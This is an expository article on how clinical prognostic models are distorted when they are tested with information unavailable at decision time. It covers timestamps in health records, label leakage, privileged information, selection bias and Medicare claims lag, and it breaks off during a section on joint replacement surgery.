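# Prediction with information that is missing at decision time: clinical prognostic models and the testing of AI

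## What a prognostic model may know, and when

A prognostic model is a rule that uses facts about a patient to estimate the chance of a future outcome, such as death, an infection or a return to hospital. These models range from sums a doctor can do mentally to machine-learning programs that take in thousands of entries from a hospital's computers. Doctors and insurers use the estimates to choose a treatment or to identify people who need closer attention. Developers usually build and test the models on records of past patients, whose outcomes they already know. The records also contain a lot of information that nobody had when the decision was made, and a model that uses this information can score better in testing than it will in practice.

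### One patient and one decision

A doctor in an emergency department sees a woman of 71 with pneumonia and has to decide whether to send her home with tablets or admit her. The doctor can use CURB-65, which gives one point each for confusion, high blood urea, 30 or more breaths a minute, low blood pressure and an age of 65 or over. *The Battle of the Pneumonia Predictors*, a meta-analysis, lists it as one of the two most widely used scores for this decision. A patient with 0 or 1 point may be fit for treatment at home. A score of 2 favours treatment under hospital supervision, and a score of 3 or more favours admission as a severe case.

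Each of the five facts is a feature, or input to the model. The outcome is death, and the outcome window, the period in which a death counts, is 30 days. Decision time is when the doctor makes the choice that the prediction should inform. Suppose this is 15:30. The woman has 2 points, one for her age and one for breathing 32 times a minute, and the laboratory has not yet reported her urea. The result comes at 15:50 and is high, which raises her score to 3.

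Someone who tests CURB-65 on the hospital's records years later may well find the urea value filed under 14:20, when a nurse drew the blood, and so give the woman 3 points at 15:30, when the doctor's score was 2. Whether a value is available always depends on which decision the model is meant to support. If the doctor had waited twenty minutes to decide, the urea value would have been fair to use.

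A low level of the blood protein albumin also predicted death in the patients whose records were used to develop CURB-65, but the score leaves albumin out because many hospitals do not measure it routinely, especially at night. A shorter version also omits urea, so that general practitioners can use it without a laboratory at hand. Both versions use a deployment-matched feature set, which contains only the inputs that the model will have at decision time in real use, in the state they will be in then.

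### When a model can read a fact

A fact in a medical record has at least three times: when the event happens, when someone writes it down, and when it enters the database the model reads from (its storage time). The table lists all three for the woman's facts, with illustrative clock times.

| Fact | Event happens | Someone writes it down | Model can read it | Usable at 15:30? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
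| Breathing rate | 14:10 | 14:10, on paper | 14:40 | Yes |
| Urea level | 14:20, blood drawn | 15:45, in the laboratory | 15:50 | No |
| Bacteria in the blood | 14:20, blood drawn | Next evening | Next evening | No |
| Antibiotic order | 15:35 | 15:35 | 15:35 | No |
| Stay in another hospital | Three weeks earlier | One week earlier, on a bill | Five weeks later | No |
| Diagnosis codes for this stay | During the stay | After discharge | After discharge | No |

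Some databases record these times separately. MIMIC's *Core concepts*, the guide to a public database of hospital records from Boston, distinguishes the time for which staff chart an observation from the time at which they validate it for the record. A heart rate may have a chart time of 04:00 and a storage time of 04:40. The chart time can also be earlier than the measurement, because staff often file a measurement from 04:23 under 04:00, a habit left over from paper charts. A retrospective tester who sorts by chart time and makes a prediction for 04:10 would then use a heart rate that nobody had yet measured.

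In other records, the timestamp may not show when an event happened or when it was entered. Albu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation*, describe a nurse who enters a wound observation at 10:13 and dates it 08:20, the estimated time of the visit. In another example, the nurse does a task at 09:12 and records it at 11:31, but the software stamps it 08:00, the planned time. A positive blood culture result often reaches the laboratory system more than a day after the nurse takes the sample. Albu, Gao and colleagues recommend using storage time for the features, because the model will have only stored data when it makes a prediction, and sample time for the outcome, because that is when the patient was ill.

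Diagnosis codes cause particular trouble. Hospitals bill with codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD) and usually finalize them after the patient has left. The codes often have no time stamp, only a link to the admission. Some records also flag a diagnosis as present on admission. Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage* that coders add this flag after they have assigned the code, so it shows that the patient had the disease on arrival but not that anyone had entered it in the computer by then. They recommend that developers rely on storage time alone.

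### Late facts, traces of decisions and restated outcomes

The woman's earlier stay in another hospital, for heart failure, makes her more likely to die, but the model cannot use it because the bill has not arrived. Claims data consist of such bills, which care providers send to insurers with codes for diagnoses, procedures and drugs. The delay between a service and the arrival or final version of its claim is called the claims lag. A year later, the bill will appear in the insurer's database under the date of the stay, as though it had been available since then.

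Information can also be missing because the event has yet to happen. Ramadan and colleagues imagine a patient who comes in with unspecified abdominal pain, turns out to have appendicitis, goes into septic shock and dies after a cardiac arrest. On the first day the record holds only the pain. A tester who feeds in all the codes from the finished stay also gives the model the events that came later. This error can be harder to notice when a feature's name doesn't suggest that it depends on later events. Developers meant seven of the models in *Systematic review of risk prediction models for catheter-associated urinary tract infection* for use around the time of insertion or admission, but the models used the number of days the catheter stayed in, which isn't known on the day it goes in. In one study that number was 21 for infected patients and 7 for the others.

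Unlike a late bill, an antibiotic order reaches the database as soon as a doctor signs it, but the doctor signs it because they already suspect an infection. A model that raises its estimate of infection after the order is reflecting that suspicion. Researchers suspect that a sepsis model does this, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). Notes about comfort care before a death raise the same problem. *From Sentiment to Signal*, a paper on the use of clinical notes in intensive care, describes such language as "a consequence of a decision already taken". Filtering by storage time removes late bills but keeps these orders and notes. *A framework for understanding label leakage in machine learning for health care* (2023) therefore argues that the usual advice, a "no time machine rule", is not enough.

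The same problem can arise without a treatment order. Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2024), in *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites*, add that fever and a fast heartbeat may appear hours before the formal label of sepsis, when the diagnosis is already plain to anyone at the bedside. Those features are legitimate and available in time, but a prediction from them may still come too late to help. How early a prediction must come to be useful is a clinical judgement, and two careful teams could disagree.

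Other facts restate the outcome. A code for brain death predicts death in hospital almost by definition, so the prediction would be useless even if the hospital entered the code immediately. The review *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* found a milder form of this problem in models that "predict" kidney disease from the same laboratory values doctors use to define and stage it. Such a model may classify current patients well, but it does not predict future disease.

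Label leakage occurs when a model's inputs carry information about the outcome that would not be available, or not be useful, at decision time. The choice of patients can also cause it. Albu and colleagues warn against using discharge codes to select "cardiac patients" for a model that will run from admission, because no one knows on the first day who will get those codes. A related term, privileged information, refers to inputs that are available when developers train a model but absent when a hospital uses it. Training with such inputs is not necessarily a mistake, as long as the finished model can run without them.

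### What the scores measure

Most papers on prognostic models first report the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who has the outcome above a random one who does not. Suppose a model predicted the risk of death for ten patients, two of whom died. It gave those two risks of 60% and 30%. Of the eight survivors, one had a risk of 40%, one 20%, four 10% and two 5%. There are 16 ways to pair a patient who died with one who survived, and the patient who died had the higher risk in every pair except 30% against 40%. The AUROC is therefore 15/16, or about 0.94. Guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1.

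Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who go on to have the outcome. If the hospital acts on risks of 30% and above, it flags three of the ten patients, and two of them die, for a positive predictive value of 67%. The value falls as the outcome gets rarer, even when the ranking is good. If a rule flags 90% of the people who will have the outcome and 10% of the rest, half of its flags are right when one person in ten has the outcome. In *Explainable Machine Learning for Head and Neck Cancer Risk Stratification*, 0.31% of the people had the outcome. At that rate, fewer than 3 in 100 of the same rule's flags would be right.

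Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and the rates at which the outcome occurs. The ten risks above add up to two expected deaths, and two patients died. Halving every risk would leave the order, and therefore the AUROC of 0.94, unchanged, but the model would then predict one death instead of two. CURB-65 shows how much calibration can matter. The score was derived from the records of patients without cancer, and fewer than 2 in 100 of those with 0 or 1 point died. *Predicting pneumonia mortality using CURB-65, PSI, and patient characteristics* applied it at a cancer center, where 24 of 165 such "low-risk" patients, about one in seven, died within 28 days.

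These figures all depend on when the model makes its prediction. Rolnick and Weissman, writing on early warning systems, sketch how the positive predictive value of a sepsis warning rises as the patient develops a fever, becomes drowsy and loses blood pressure. The value is highest late in this progression, when the staff may no longer need a warning.

A retrospective test runs a model on stored records after the outcomes have occurred. It is quick and cheap, but the tester has to reconstruct what the database held at each decision time. In a silent trial, a hospital runs the model on current patients and hides the output from the clinicians treating them (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022, *The silent trial*). The model receives only what the live system holds at that moment, and the hospital scores the predictions once the outcomes are known.

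The difference can be large. At Duke University's hospitals, a model of sepsis in children had an AUROC of about 0.94 on old records, including records from a later period than the training data. *A case study on deep learning label leakage* (Tang, Gao and colleagues, 2023) reports that in a silent trial the model raised some 30 alarms a day instead of the expected 2. The developers had cut off the old records of septic children at the onset of sepsis and left the others running, so a short record had become a sign of sepsis. On live data, every child who had just arrived had a short record. The leak came from this trimming, not from any late or improper entry in the records. When the developers retrained the model without the processing step that had exposed record length, its AUROC on old records fell to 0.78. A review described in Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for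 safer AI use in medicine* (2026) found wide variation in how researchers run silent trials and a lack of clear guidelines.

### Two faults that resemble label leakage

Developers divide their records into a part for training and a part for testing. If the same patient appears in both, the model can do better on the test by using quirks of that patient that will not help with anyone new. Lasko and colleagues report that the developers of CheXNet, a model for chest X-rays, at first split their data by image and so had patients in both parts. The remedy is to split by patient, since the overlap can remain even when every input would be available in real use. In *Continuous imputation of blood gas and metabolic panel laboratory values*, an intensive care study, the researchers kept each patient in only one part of the data. When they estimated a blood value, they also withheld all such results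 from the same hour and the hour before.

A model can also fail because the population or the equipment has changed, which researchers call dataset shift. Kwong and colleagues tested a model that predicted from ultrasound images whether an infant's swollen kidney would need surgery. Its AUROC fell from 0.90 in the retrospective test, which used no future information, to 0.50 in the silent trial. The new patients were younger, but most of the drop came from a change in the image file format. When the team saved the new images in the old format, the AUROC rose to 0.85.

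Unlike dataset shift, label leakage can make a score misleading even for the hospital, year and patients that the records came from. The AUROC may correctly measure how well the model recovers the outcome from the finished record, but the doctor at 15:30 has only an unfinished one. If a test uses inputs that are missing in real use, what can we learn from its score about how the model will perform without them?

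## How missing information distorts a test: the formal account

A score obtained with the late information sets an upper limit on how well anyone could predict without it, but the score alone doesn't show how far below that limit the real performance lies. Of two models with the same excellent score, one may be useful and the other worthless once that information is gone. Developers usually try to prevent this with a rule about time.

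### The "no time machine" rule

In *Leakage in data mining*, Kaufman and colleagues (2012) define leakage as information about the target that "should not be legitimately available to mine from". They wrote after disputes over leakage in several public data-mining competitions. When the target lies in the future, the usual standard of legitimacy is the "no time machine" rule, which excludes any input from after the moment of prediction. To follow this rule, they recommend a "learn-predict separation", in which developers mark which facts are legitimate for a given prediction and keep the model's learning stage separate from its prediction stage.

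Formally, an input satisfies the rule if a fixed formula can compute it from *R(t)* alone, where *t* is the decision time and *R(t)* is all the records that the database held by then. *When Can We Trust Early Warnings?* (2026), a paper on predicting students' results from the logs of their course software, states the rule this way and adds that developers must cut off the records at *t* before they average, add up or join anything. Suppose a developer computes each patient's highest creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function, over the whole hospital stay and files it under the admission date. Deleting every entry dated after the first day will leave that maximum in place, even if the patient reached it on day six.

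The same definition suggests checking that none of the inputs change when the records from after *t* are altered and the inputs are recomputed. Fonseca (2026), in *Look-Ahead-Freedom as Temporal Non-Interference*, develops this idea for trading systems, where people test strategies on old prices and face the same temptation. Fonseca warns that existing detectors cover one channel at a time, so there may be a leak even when a detector finds none.

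### Why timing is not enough

An input can satisfy the rule and still distort the test, as antibiotic orders show. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022) gives the example of a model that predicts high blood pressure from inputs that include the use of blood pressure drugs. The prescription may have been in the record for years, but anyone who knows of it hardly needs the prediction. Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that judging whether an input is legitimate takes knowledge of the field, and that the answer can differ from one problem to the next.

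Davis and colleagues, in *A framework for understanding label leakage in machine learning for health care*, object to the rule on similar grounds and ask developers to consider the cadence, perspective and applicability of the predictions. They also say that some leakage is appropriate, which a strict rule about time doesn't allow for.

Cadence, on a natural reading, is when and how often a model runs. Albu and colleagues observe that timing errors matter most for models that update their predictions throughout a stay, and less for a model that runs once at the end, for example to predict readmission. If a laboratory result is timestamped five hours too early, a model that runs every hour will use it in five predictions made before it was available, while a model that runs at discharge three days later is unaffected.

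Perspective can be understood as the standpoint of the person who needs the answer. A hospital's infection team counting last month's cases can reasonably use antibiotic orders and discharge codes, but a doctor who wants a warning cannot. Applicability would then concern the patients and decisions that the prediction is for. An antibiotic order is of no use to a model meant to warn about sepsis in patients whom nobody yet suspects of having it, because those patients don't have one. A model that estimates the risk of death among patients already being treated for sepsis may use the same order.

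On this view, whether an input leaks depends on how the model will be used. This makes leakage harder to check, because a program can enforce a cutoff at *t*, but answering the questions that Davis and colleagues raise takes someone who knows the ward. The timing rule is still a sensible minimum, since it removes late entries.

### Three scores that a test can confuse

Let X stand for the inputs available at decision time and Z for everything else in the finished record. There are then three different scores to keep apart:

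- The full-record score belongs to a model that learned from X and Z and has both in the test.
- The blank-input score belongs to the same model when Z is blank, as it will be in use.
- The X-only score belongs to the best model that anyone could build from X alone.

If the developers have plenty of data, the full-record AUROC is at least as high as the X-only AUROC, which is at least as high as the blank-input AUROC. The best model of X and Z can do no worse than the best X-only model because it could ignore Z. The blank-input model also ranks patients by X alone, and no such ranking can beat the best X-only model. The size of the gaps depends on how much of the useful information is in X, which we cannot tell from the full-record score.

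In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 100 die. X is a fact known on arrival, such as low blood pressure, and is present in 60 of the patients who die and 180 of the 900 who survive. Z is a palliative care code that the hospital adds late in the stay, and is present in 70 of those who die and 18 of those who survive. Both among the patients who die and among those who survive, patients with X are as likely to have Z as patients without X. The table gives the average number of patients with each combination, so some numbers are fractions.

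| X | Z | Die | Survive | Risk of death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Present | 42 | 3.6 | 92.1% |
| Absent | Present | 28 | 14.4 | 66.0% |
| Present | Absent | 18 | 176.4 | 9.3% |
| Absent | Absent | 12 | 705.6 | 1.7% |

A model with enough data will learn the risks in the last column. To find its AUROC, we pair each of the 100 patients who die with each of the 900 survivors, which makes 90,000 pairs. The patient who dies has the higher risk in about 75,046 pairs (42 × 896.4, plus 28 × 882, plus 18 × 705.6). Another 12,197 pairs are ties, which count half. The total is about 81,144, and dividing by 90,000 gives an AUROC of 0.90.

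At decision time, no patient has a palliative care code yet. Hospital software often stores a zero both for a code that has not arrived and for a condition the patient does not have. The model therefore now gives all 240 patients with X a risk of 9.3% and the other 760 a risk of 1.7%. The patient who dies has the higher predicted risk in 43,200 pairs (60 × 720), and 39,600 pairs are ties. Counting each tie as half gives 63,000 out of 90,000, an AUROC of 0.70.

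The predicted number of deaths also falls. The model predicts 22.2 deaths among the patients with X (240 × 9.3%) and 12.7 among the rest (760 × 1.7%), or about 35 in all, when 100 patients will die. It learned those low risks from patients who still had no code at the end of their stay, a group that excluded most of those who died. In use, it applies the same risks to every patient whose code is blank, including those who will receive the code later.

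A model of X alone would give the patients with X a risk of 25% (60 of 240) and the others 5.3% (40 of 760). Its AUROC is also 0.70, but it predicts 100 deaths. Suppose the hospital reviews everyone with a risk of 20% or more:

| | Full model, Z filled in | Full model, Z blank | Model of X alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Predicted deaths | 100 | 35 | 100 |
| Patients flagged | 88 | 0 | 240 |
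| Deaths among those flagged | 70 | 0 | 60 |

In the test, the full model finds 70 of the 100 deaths with few false alarms, but on the ward it flags nobody. The X-only model finds 60 of the deaths, though it flags many more patients than the full model did in the test. The two models would look equally good if compared only by their AUROC in use.

Small changes to the example greatly alter the scores. If X were equally common among those who die and those who survive, it would be useless, and both scores without Z would be 0.50. The full-record score would still be 0.84, entirely because of the late code.

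Leaving Z blank can also damage the ranking. Suppose staff enter the palliative care code for 59 of the 60 dying patients with X, but for only 11 of the 40 dying patients without X. They also enter it for 4 survivors with X and 14 without. The totals for X and Z are the same as before, and the AUROC with the full record is 0.87. But among patients with no code, those with X have a risk of 0.6% and those without X a risk of 3.9%. When Z is blank for everyone, the model therefore ranks patients with X below those without it, although patients with X are more likely to die. Its AUROC is 0.30, worse than guessing, while a model of X alone would reach 0.70.

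Developers can sometimes repair the full model without starting again if they know how often Z will eventually appear. In the original example, 19% of the patients with X will receive the code and 81% will not. Averaging the two risks in those proportions (19% of 92.1% plus 81% of 9.3%) gives 25%, the same as the X-only risk. Skipping this step amounts to assuming that Z will never appear.

Developers can measure the loss in real data by removing the suspect inputs and retraining. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) did this in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, using ten kinds of model that identify people who have had a heart attack. Removing two inputs that tend to follow a diagnosis lowered every model's AUROC from about 0.89 to 0.84. This comparison estimates the gap between the full-record and X-only scores,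 but finding out how an existing model will perform on the ward requires running that model with Z blank.

### Training with information that will be missing

A developer who has Z for past patients may still want to use it. Vapnik and Vashist (2009), in *A New Learning Paradigm*, showed how to use such inputs in training only. They compared this privileged information to a teacher's explanations, which students hear in class but must do without in the exam. In one experiment, they trained a model to predict a value in a time series, using training data that included values from later in the series. The finished model received none of these later values, so its test remained fair.

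Their method uses the privileged inputs to judge how difficult each training case is. A patient who dies unexpectedly can distort a model that is fitted closely to every case. If Z shows that the case was exceptional, the method can allow a larger error on it. In theory, under favourable conditions, the excess error shrinks in proportion to 1/*n* for *n* training cases, instead of 1/√*n*. Cutting that error to a tenth would then take ten times as many patients, while ordinary training might need a hundred times as many.

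*Unifying distillation and privileged information* (Lopez-Paz, Bottou and colleagues, 2016) connects this idea with distillation, a technique in which one model learns from the output of another. A "teacher" model learns to predict the outcome from the privileged inputs. It then gives each training patient an estimated risk, which contains more detail than whether the patient died or survived. A "student" model that has only X learns by minimizing (1 − λ) times its error against the real outcomes plus λ times its error against the teacher's estimates, where λ is a weight between 0 and 1 that developers choose.

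In the example of the 1,000 patients, a teacher with both X and Z would give the patients with X a risk of either 92.1% or 9.3%, depending on Z. The student can't tell these patients apart, so at best it can learn their average risk, which is again 25%. The student can't beat the best score possible from X alone with unlimited data, however good the teacher is.

The benefit is that the student can reach that score with fewer patients. A patient with a 25% risk either dies or survives, so outcomes vary more than the teacher's estimates do. For patients with X, the variance of the outcome is 0.188 and that of the teacher's estimates is 0.106, so 56 patients with estimates from a perfect teacher would estimate the average as precisely as 100 with outcomes alone. But the teacher also has to learn from data. If it counted deaths among the same patients that the student uses, averaging its estimates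 would give the same 60 in 240, and the student would gain nothing. The approach is most promising when the teacher can learn from other patients, or when Z makes the outcome so easy to predict that a small sample is enough.

The benefit also depends on whether the student can use X to express what the teacher has learned. In simulations by Lopez-Paz and colleagues, the student improved a lot when the same few of many features were relevant in every case and the privileged input identified them. It improved very little when the relevant features differed from case to case, or when the privileged input was a clean copy of features that the student received only with noise. A palliative care code may also help little if it reflects a conversation with the family about which X contains no information. The student may also reproduce the teacher's errors.

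### Patients whose inputs happen to be on record

A test can obey the timing rule for every input and still be distorted by which patients it includes. The Kidney Failure Risk Equation estimates whether someone with chronic kidney disease will reach kidney failure within two or five years. Its common version needs the patient's age, sex, estimated kidney filtration from a blood test, and the amount of albumin in the urine. A doctor who has all four can legitimately use them, but many doctors do not order the urine test. Delord (2026), in *Selection and Collider Restriction Bias Due to Predictor Availability in Prognostic Models*, cites a review of 59 studies in 24 countries, which found that 81.3% of patients with the disease had their filtration monitored but only 47.4% had the urine test. In British primary care, fewer than 25% of patients at the relevant stages had the urine test within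 a year.

Someone who tests the equation on stored records can normally include only the patients who have all four values. Leaving out the others would do little harm if doctors ordered the urine test at random, but they order it for patients who worry them. If disease severity is the only reason they order it, the included patients are sicker than the clinic's patients as a whole, although the model may still describe that group correctly.

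Delord is more concerned about a case in which poor filtration and a doctor's general impression of risk independently prompt the urine test. The doctor's impression comes from symptoms and from other diseases such as diabetes. Statisticians call the decision to test a collider, because it has two causes. Suppose that half of all patients have poor filtration, that half look ill to the doctor, and that the two are unrelated. Kidney failure follows in 2% of patients with neither problem, 10% of those with one and 18% of those with both. Among all patients, the risk is 14% with poor filtration and 6% without it, a difference of 8 points. But if only patients with at least one problem have the urine test, and the sample is limited to them, everyone in it with good filtration looks ill. Their risk is 10%, while the risk with poor filtration is still 14%. The difference is now 4 points, so a model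 built on this sample would understate the importance of filtration by half.

Delord argues from causal diagrams and does not estimate the size of the error for the kidney equation, which has performed well in many validation studies. Still, the figures on testing point to a practical problem. The urine value belongs to Z for most of the British patients, and a study that leaves those patients out cannot show how well doctors could predict for them. Delord suggests simpler models and studies that follow patients forward in time.

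### Treatment as an input

Doctors know which drugs a patient already takes, so current treatment also passes the timing rule, but including it can mislead when the prediction is meant to guide treatment. In *The risks of risk assessment*, van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2024) discuss PREDICT, a New Zealand model of the five-year risk of cardiovascular disease based on more than 400,000 people. For a woman who smokes, has a systolic blood pressure of 120 and takes blood pressure drugs, the model gives a risk of 11%. If the doctor changes the drug entry to "no" and leaves everything else the same, the predicted risk falls to 8%.

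She should not stop taking them. The likely explanation is that doctors prescribed the drugs to people with a history of high blood pressure, which raises the risk and which the model does not include. Both percentages may be accurate, one for people like her who take the drugs and the other for people like her who don't. A retrospective test or a silent trial would confirm them. But neither group shows what would happen to her if she stopped, which is a question about cause and effect.

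Leaving treated patients out of the data does not solve the problem. A model built only on people without the drugs would still give her a risk of about 8%, for the same reason. Van Geloven and colleagues report a review of 58 studies that predicted outcomes for patients on ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. All 58 included only patients who had received ECMO, yet the main stated aim of 11 was to help decide who should receive it.

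Ignoring treatment altogether can also be dangerous, and the best-known example involves pneumonia. A 1997 model estimated hospital patients' risk of death, and its developers hoped that doctors could send low-risk patients home. Patients with asthma appeared to be at low risk because hospitals had usually given them intensive care at once. As Lasko and colleagues explain, the model estimated how likely a patient was to survive with normal hospital treatment, while its users wanted to know how likely the patient was to survive at home. The developers had openly assumed that the two probabilities would be similar for low-risk patients. Later accounts overlooked that assumption and blamed machine learning.

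Van Geloven and colleagues want developers to name the treatment decision in advance and to predict the outcome under each option. Developers can do this with ordinary prediction methods if they have data from randomized trials, but trials are often small and exclude many kinds of patient. With routine records, developers need causal methods and have to defend the assumptions behind them. If a model is only meant to help a hospital plan its beds, the risk under usual care may be the right thing to predict.

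### Clinical judgment in the record

Treatment is one of several ways the opinions of doctors and nurses enter a model. Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* that this problem is separate from timing and needs its own test. An unplanned blood test or a call to a specialist, like an antibiotic order, can pass the timing rule and still mean that the team has already noticed something. Judgment can also shape the outcome, for instance when researchers date the start of an infection by the first antibiotic.

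Yang and colleagues cite supporting work on about 42.9 million hospital stays. Models that had only administrative data and the activity of the care team, without laboratory results, vital signs or notes, came close to the published scores of models with the full record. Staff activity clearly carries a lot of information about what will happen. The overall scores do not show how well such models would perform before the staff become concerned.

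Yang and colleagues propose that testers choose an observable sign of recognition in advance, such as the first note of suspicion or the first order for a relevant test, and evaluate only the predictions made before it. They concede that the sign will be imperfect. A worried nurse may take a patient's blood pressure more often long before anyone writes down a suspicion, so the data can still reflect staff judgment after the orders are removed. The cutoff also changes which patients are in the test and how many of them have the outcome, so the resulting drop in score doesn't measure how much the model relied on staff judgment.

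Cutting off records can also remove useful information. *From Sentiment to Signal* recommends that studies of clinical notes routinely report results without the last 24 and 48 hours of each stay, but acknowledges that for patients who die, this removes the period when a useful conflict between the notes and the patient's physical state is most likely to appear.

Lasko and colleagues object less to such inputs. A radiologist wants to know who ordered a scan and why, and Lasko and colleagues see no reason a model should not use the same clues. They warn that removing every pattern that depends on how a hospital works could ruin a model's performance. Their argument is persuasive for a model that ranks patients who are already under investigation, but not for one meant to alert staff to patients they have overlooked, since those patients will have produced few of the clues.

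For that use, Yang and colleagues ask for a comparison that does not depend on what the staff did. In their example, reviewers judge whether each patient has departed from the expected recovery on the third day after pancreatic surgery. They see only what was in the record by 06:00 and do not know who later developed a complication. If the model raises its alarm after the reviewers could see the change but before the staff recorded any suspicion or ordered a test, the hospital has some evidence that the alarm could have helped.

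## Insurance claims: how late they arrive and what models built on them can predict

The bill for a hospital stay takes weeks to reach the insurer and can change for months after that. Researchers still build many prognostic models on claims data, because one insurer's files can cover millions of people and all the hospitals and clinics they visit. Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over, publishes detailed figures on the delay. The figures cover traditional Medicare, which pays for each service separately.

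### From discharge to the research file

The woman with pneumonia had been in another hospital with heart failure three weeks earlier. Suppose she went home from that hospital on 10 July 2023. No bill exists that day, because a coder first has to read the finished chart and record the principal diagnosis (the main reason for the stay), secondary diagnoses and procedures. The billing office then sends the claim on 24 July. A two-week delay is fairly typical. *Timely estimation of National Admission, readmission, and observation-stay rates in medicare patients* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2020) reports a median of 17 days between discharge and claim submission.

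According to the Chronic Conditions Warehouse's *Original Medicare Claims and Part D Events Maturity* (2026), a guide for people who use Medicare's research data, providers have up to a year from the date of service to send a claim. The claim goes to one of Medicare's payment contractors, which decides whether to pay and how much, a step insurers call adjudication. After that decision, the provider can still correct or cancel the claim, and the contractor can adjust it, sometimes repeatedly. The final version may be a cancellation, or may show a negative payment because Medicare has taken money back.

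In the example, the woman came to the emergency department with pneumonia on 31 July. The claim entered the database that the model reads five weeks later, on 4 September, so the model could not use it when she came in.

The Warehouse treats services from July 2023 as complete in August 2024. By then the woman's earlier stay passes any filter based on service dates. A researcher needs to know when the contractor processed the claim to find out that nobody could have used it on 31 July. Medicare keeps this information. The database Li and colleagues used stores every version of a claim with a processing time stamp, so a tester could reconstruct roughly what the database held on a given past date.

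Insurers can also receive information before the service date. Contractors process about 9% of claims for durable medical equipment, such as wheelchairs and home oxygen, before that date because they handle the claim when the provider orders the equipment. Excluding claims with service dates after the prediction date would therefore discard some information the insurer already had.

### What a present-on-admission flag means

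Hospital claims in the United States also mark which diagnoses were present on admission. Ramadan and colleagues pointed out that coders add this flag only after assigning the codes, when they can see the whole chart.

Suppose the woman is admitted with pneumonia on Monday, and a scan on Wednesday shows a tumour in the same lung. The tumour must have been there on Monday, so the coder flags it as present on admission, even though the doctors didn't know about it then. If a tester gives a model all the flagged diagnoses for a prediction on Monday, they include a diagnosis that came from Wednesday's scan. The flag is useful for comparing hospitals because it helps separate the illnesses patients arrived with from the complications they developed there.

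Developers who want diagnosis codes at admission can use codes from earlier bills instead of codes from the current stay, without necessarily losing accuracy. On 9.2 million Medicare admissions in 2019, models that used codes from the year before admission averaged an AUROC of 0.76 across nine outcomes, including sepsis, kidney injury and death within 90 days. Models that used the present-on-admission codes from the current stay averaged 0.73 and did better for only one outcome, death in the hospital (0.84 against 0.82).

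The models based on earlier bills still used information they would lack in practice, because they included every claim with a service date in the year before admission, whether or not it would have arrived by the time of the prediction. If some of the codes were missing, the models would probably underestimate the risk.

### How long Medicare waits for its claims

The Chronic Conditions Warehouse tracked all claims for July 2023 services until August 2024. The table gives the percentage that contractors had received by the end of each month. A claim counts as received once a contractor has processed at least a first version of it. The next calculation uses the last column, which averages the three months.

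| Type of claim | End of July | End of August | End of September | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital inpatient | 43.6% | 92.6% | 96.2% | 77% |
| Hospital outpatient | 42.1% | 91.2% | 95.0% | 76% |
| Doctors and similar providers | 45.6% | 89.4% | 94.1% | 76% |
| Home health care | 26.1% | 77.2% | 88.3% | 64% |
| Skilled nursing facility | 1.6% | 82.7% | 92.8% | 59% |
| Hospice | 4.9% | 89.7% | 95.2% | 63% |

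These are percentages of the claims that had arrived by August 2024, so they exclude later ones. The inpatient figure for July fits the median of 17 days that Li and colleagues found. At the end of the month, the average July discharge was about two weeks old, and slightly less than half of the claims had arrived.

Claims from hospices and nursing facilities arrive much more slowly in the first month, probably because many bill for a month at a time. At the end of the service month, 95% of hospice claims have yet to arrive. This delay matters a great deal for predicting death. Patients qualify for Medicare's hospice benefit when doctors expect them to live six months or less, so a hospice claim is one of the clearest signs of approaching death in claims data.

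Final versions of claims take longer to arrive. Contractors had the final version of 38.7% of inpatient claims by the end of July, 86.2% by the end of August and 91.5% by the end of September. The share passed 95% four months after the service month, while home health claims took five months to reach that level.

Most of these corrections, however, would make little difference to a prognostic model. Among inpatient claims that arrived in the service month, about 1.1% later had a change in the primary diagnosis, while 5.2% had a change in the payment. Li and colleagues also found that revisions did not affect the principal diagnosis. Developers therefore have more reason to worry about missing claims than about claims that will change. However, the Warehouse's figures do not include changes to secondary diagnoses, which many models also use.

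Prescription records arrive sooner. For drugs dispensed in January 2023, Medicare had 77.1% of the records by the end of the month and 99.4% a month later. Only 80.3% were final by then, because insurers' drug plans can revise their records until the middle of the following year.

### The last 90 days before a treatment decision

Suppose a patient and a surgeon decide on 30 September whether to operate, and claims from July, August and September arrive at the pace shown in the table. Medicare's contractors would have 96.2% of July's inpatient claims, 92.6% of August's and 43.6% of September's. If the patient used the same amount of care each month, the contractors would have 77% of inpatient claims, 64% of home health claims and 59% of skilled nursing claims for roughly the last 90 days.

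Patients often need more care as a serious decision approaches, which makes the gap larger. If a patient saw doctors once in July, twice in August and seven times in September, the contractors would on average have about six of the ten bills, and nearly all the missing ones would be for September visits.

Anyone who gets claims data from Medicare or another insurer may have to wait longer. *Predicting Hospitalizations From Electronic Health Record Data* (Morawski and colleagues, 2020) describes a typical delay of three months at Atrius Health, a large group of medical practices in Massachusetts that receives claims from public and commercial insurers. With that delay, a model would have no claims from the patient's last 90 days. Researchers who link Medicare claims to Veterans Affairs health records typically wait one to two years, according to *Do functional status and Medicare claims data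 improve the predictive accuracy* (Deardorff, Jing and colleagues, 2022).

The claims available to a model therefore depend on who runs it. Medicare could have about three quarters of a patient's recent hospital claims on a day when the patient's own clinic had none. Selecting claims by service date would include all of them in both cases, even those that had not yet arrived.

### Joint replacements that come too late

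Replacing a worn hip or knee is painful, and patients can take months to recover. Someone who dies soon afterwards has gone through this for little benefit. In *Prediction Policy Problems*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015) asked whether a model could identify such patients "using only data available at the time of the surgery".

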